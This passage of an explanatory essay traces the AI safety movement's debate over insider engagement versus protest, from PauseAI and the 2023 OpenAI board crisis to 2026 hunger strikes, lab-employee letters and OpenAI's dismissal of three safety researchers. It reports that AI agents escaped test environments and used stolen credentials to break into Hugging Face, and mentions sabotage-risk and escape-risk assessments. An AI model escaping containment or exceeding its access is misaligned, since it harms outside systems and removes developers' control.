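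Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, came from animal welfare and effective altruism. In 2023 she argued that safety advocates had neglected the public out of habit. Polls suggested that most Americans wanted AI to slow down. Protesters could say this openly, while people who hoped to work at a lab or had friends at one had to be careful what they said. She had seen in animal welfare that polite negotiators often get more from a company when other people are picketing it. She also argued that the burden of proof should fall on the companies, because people should not have to prove that a product will kill them before they object to it.

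Elmore's approach put the insiders at some risk, because lab staff and officials might not distinguish them from the protesters. She partly avoided Alexander's objection that shaming would hurt the most careful labs when she led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023, over the company's practice of publishing its models for anyone to download and modify.

Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, which had given rise to ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbied politicians instead of marching. In an essay, Leahy and Gabe, a co-author who gave only that name, accused the insiders of lying about their views. They reported that many advocates told them in private that all progress towards AGI should stop, but recommended something milder in public to keep their influence with labs and politicians. The essay's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's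 promise to add specific safeguards as its models reach specific levels of danger. Leahy and Gabe wrote that the lying also hurt them in practice, because politicians concluded that hardly anyone in AI safety wanted a stop.

One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, thought no social movement had made progress by refusing to compromise. A third asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the labs' safety teams believed that progress should stop at all, since honest disagreement would look the same from outside. Leahy and Gabe had singled out Christiano for his silence. In a post on the same day, he defended responsible scaling policies but wrote that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. He apparently held both views sincerely, but until then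 politicians had mostly heard about the scaling policies.

### OpenAI loses the advocates' trust

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying without giving details that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Altman returned after five days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board.

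Toner said the following May that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly misinformed directors about the company's safety procedures. She also said that he had misled other directors to push her out after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Lawyers who investigated for the new board had found in March that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

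So the dispute was about more than safety. It still damaged the case for working with the labs, because Open Philanthropy had paid for a seat on this board in 2017, hoping to oversee the lab. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft could make the decision unworkable.

OpenAI's safety staff began to leave soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, and OpenAI disbanded the "superalignment" team they had led, which was meant to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In July 2023 the company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken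 a backseat to shiny products".

Kokotajlo also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Days after Leike left, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI, or even mention the promise, or else risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to the shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Advocates now had reason to reconsider the friendly departures of earlier years, because those employees might have stayed silent about their views of OpenAI under similar agreements.

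In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter entitled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to report dangers to directors, regulators and independent experts, and promise not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter.

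Within two weeks of resigning, Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same research rather than joining the protesters. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. Both still thought a lab was the right place to work on alignment. In July Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also barred criticism, and promised not to enforce them against anyone with a safety concern.

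### The dispute over job adverts

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, had sent many people towards the labs. That summer a member of the movement publicly urged it to take OpenAI off its job board. The critic argued that OpenAI had shown itself too reckless and manipulative to deserve free recruits by breaking its promise of computing power and silencing departing staff. The critic accepted that a few people with a clear plan might still do good at OpenAI, but said they could find it without a job board. The critic also favoured dropping Anthropic's adverts, but thought that case less clear.

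The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and no longer trusted it to put existential safety first. But the manager replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and that safety staff at a bad company could still do important work. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles. The critic answered that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment" and that 80,000 Hours was relying on the company's own descriptions. Another participant thought anyone who learned of OpenAI only from the board was unlikely to help much, while the board's reputation might persuade a hesitant applicant to accept a job there. 80,000 Hours rewrote its disclaimers and kept the listings.

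Its general advice on working at AI companies also became more cautious, though it still counted some of their safety jobs among the most valuable anywhere. It warned readers that colleagues might gradually change their views and that generous pay could make it hard to leave. It rejected the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. It argued that companies hire the candidate they expect to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, a good recruit makes the harm worse.

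### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the advocates also tried to pass a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. The bill covered only very large models, mainly those that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and protect whistleblowers. The state could sue a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe.

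Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 to license powerful AI, and Kokotajlo and his former colleague William Saunders wrote that they were disappointed by OpenAI's position but not surprised. Anthropic at first asked for changes, above all that the state not be able to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of them, and in August Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged him to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

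Many advocates had favoured such modest bills because they thought a pause was politically impossible. Some now concluded that the companies would fight a small demand as hard as a large one, so they might as well ask for what they wanted. That reasoning fits OpenAI, Google and Meta better than Anthropic, which had negotiated over the bill and then cautiously came to favour it.

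## 2025 to 2026: direct opposition grows while cooperation continues

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the case for a halt to general readers with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that engineers grow a modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model would pursue if it became powerful. They expected a superintelligence made this way to have aims incompatible with human survival, and they called for an international treaty to stop anyone from building one.

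On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The ban had no end date, unlike the six-month pause the institute had called for in 2023, but it was narrower, because labs could go on training models that fell short of superintelligence. Hinton signed the statement, though he had not signed the 2023 letter. Other signatories included Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, although all three had agreed in 2023 that AI might cause extinction.

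### Hunger strikes and a lockdown

Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office at the start of September 2025. Two weeks later, the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, held his strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He had found a short PauseAI protest frustrating, and he told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that campaigners put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

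He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major company agreed to do the same. Grace's game between two developers suggests that a lab might accept because it would give up nothing until the others agreed. Trazzi stopped after a week. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. According to UnHerd (2026), neither company responded.

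Other advocates disagreed about whether the strikes were useful. On an effective altruism forum, one reader reported the announcement of Reichstadter's strike to the moderators, arguing that it would impress only people who already agreed and might lead others to harm themselves. Another thought effective altruists were too quick to dismiss such tactics.

In late November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI purportedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Stop AI expelled its co-founder Kirchner, who seemed to have lost faith in non-violence, at least briefly. His colleagues also called the emergency services. He then disappeared, and his intentions remained unclear.

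### The protests of 2026

Trazzi later helped organise Stop the AI Race, which marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI in March 2026. He told reporters that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself might drive humanity extinct, and Futurism quoted his claim that the march was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* that on 11 July hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a "Stop the AI Race" banner. These crowds were large for the cause. Elmore had once explained PauseAI's small turnouts by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

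The next arrests came on 10 August, when more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and an anti-AI group called QuitGPT had organised the occupation. According to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026), the students complained about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in politics, and one sign read "OpenAI bought my senator". The organisers' complaints did not include extinction.

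On 20 October, a non-profit called Irreplaceable held "Freeze AI Now" rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions had launched it in August. It wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". An organiser from Stop the AI Race also spoke there. His group and the unions could both demand a freeze even if they feared quite different things.

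Existential risk was again the main theme on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering on record. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and many of them wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also reported that some protesters were worried about a financial bubble. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors and said they would release them with a ticket and a court date. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, pointed out that Anthropic itself had warned in its paperwork for investors that advanced AI might "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

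Four days later Elliot Callender, who was 22, began a hunger strike at the same address. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. These demands went much further than the conditional promise Trazzi had asked of DeepMind. But TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Callender had listed eight conditions and would end the strike if any one of them was met. On 2 December, the strike's tenth day, Pho (2026) noted in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that few advocates were open to drastic measures, even though they were warning of an apocalypse.

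### Lab employees ask for a brake

By then some of the strongest warnings were coming from the labs' own staff. In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

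On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

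The signatories accepted Alexander's old point that no lab could slow down alone, and concluded that governments had to make it possible for all of them to do so. But a company can support creating the means to slow down without agreeing to use them. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. Two days later OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

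### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in seven posts on X, which had more than 115 million views by the next day. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, so he was a capabilities researcher rather than a member of a safety team. He had spent three years in the industry, mostly at OpenAI, with the last four months at Anthropic.

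He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, because both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the researcher thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway, on the theory that nobody else would be as careful. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions and wanted a coordinated slowdown, possibly with a temporary ban on making models more capable.

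Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought his colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on. His evidence is therefore a prediction from someone who had seen two labs from the inside, one of them briefly. He had little to gain financially. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and although he still had a stake in OpenAI, he criticised that company too.

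Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He defended Anthropic, saying it "is trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about far more capable successors (The Rundown AI, *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

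The newsletter The Code archived a fuller defence of staying, in which an Anthropic safety researcher told Coxon that the work might make extinction less likely. The researcher wrote that the plan, as far as there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. This is a more fragile version of the case Anthropic's founders had made for studying large models, because it relies on the models to do alignment work that people have not managed.

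Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger and mostly about the state of the science. Their jobs partly explain why they acted differently. A lab that loses a pretraining researcher has one fewer person making its models more powerful, but a lab that loses its head of alignment science may carry on training without someone who was trying to make those models safe. Both men could therefore have been right about their own jobs. They disagreed about the lab, because Hubinger's work also helps persuade recruits, customers and officials that Anthropic can be trusted with the technology. Coxon stood with the protesters outside the company's offices on 19 November.

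### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

News came out on 1 October that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, the three denied this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

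Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The three also feared that the company's account of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

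OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no further details.

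Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts might be true, since someone can break a confidentiality policy for the sake of safety. Either way, the three were still working inside a lab and helping outsiders check it, as advocates of engagement had recommended since 2017, and they lost their jobs over how they did it.

### Advocates who moved closer to the labs

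Karnofsky, by contrast, had joined Anthropic's staff in early 2025, eight years after he took a seat on OpenAI's board. The move fits the case he had made for taking that seat. He was also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his choice can't be taken as an impartial judgment of the company.

He helped write a new kind of document there, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In the October 2025 report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against people's wishes in ways that led to a catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger reviewed the report from inside the company and METR from outside.

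METR's access widened in 2026. Early in the year Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised one of 3 March, and said it would publish a further review if the public version had changes that materially affected its opinions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the danger that AI agents inside AI companies might escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment.

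METR read Anthropic's unredacted report, which no protester could have done, but only because Anthropic chose to share it. Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI suggests how easily a company might make such contacts risky for its staff.

The labs also made some concessions after that summer's incidents. MPR News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, and that Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". According to Nolan, the two companies also took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly in response to the letter their employees had signed.

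Both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time, and OpenAI's new training run began a month after the letter. The pauses were therefore much narrower than the halt the Future of Life Institute had requested in 2023.

### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

The case for a mass movement starts with how fragile insiders' gains had proved. Insiders helped to shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded, and the European Union's AI Act, which by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Its backers included OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Advocates could not match that money but might be able to mobilise voters.

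Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, argued in a 2025 report that most AI safety advocacy was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that successful movements use many tactics at once, and gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked them, but Social Change Lab, citing its own research, credits them with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed.

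PauseAI's American branch accepts anyone who backs its proposed solutions, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. One of its organisers, Felix de Simone, said the climate movement had learned decades ago not to trust industry, and objected that some AI safety advocates still sorted the labs into good and bad. ControlAI has paid online video makers to explain the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a wider campaign of this sort, in which the researcher Jeffrey Ladish appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. The trailer for a documentary featuring Ladish had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though view counts do not measure how many people changed their minds or their votes.

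The policy writer Anton Leicht had made the opposing case in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He argued that few people worry about AI because they think it could cause extinction, so a broad movement would have to recruit on jobs, the environment and dislike of big technology companies, and he expected those concerns to gradually take over. He also argued that a mass movement needs a simple, fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, for example, would have had an unworkable demand within two years.

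Leicht also worried that opposition organised with safety funders' money would be discredited. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. He thought senators voted this way because they believed the opposition was genuine, and that they would have discounted it if they had found safety funders paying to organise it. He accepted that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, which is difficult if the same donors fund both. He preferred small organisations that each speak for one group, such as young people or artists, on one issue.

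Later events partly bear him out. The Washington occupation and many of the signs at "Freeze AI Now" were about the grievances he listed. But climate groups and unions organised those protests themselves, so they were more a second movement growing alongside the safety movement than outsiders capturing it. Safety advocates could not have prevented that by staying out of protests. The protests they did lead, in July and November 2026, focused mostly on the AI race and recursive self-improvement.

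The evidence weakly suggests that direct opposition has not discredited safety advocates as Leicht feared. The lockdown at OpenAI was the kind of episode he had worried about, yet eight months later more than a thousand lab employees signed a call for the means to slow AI down. His criticism applies more to paid videos than to marches, because an opponent can trace the money. His own example gives some support to both sides, since PauseAI also campaigned against the Senate proposal, and he thought this did no harm only because its part was so small compared with Bannon's.
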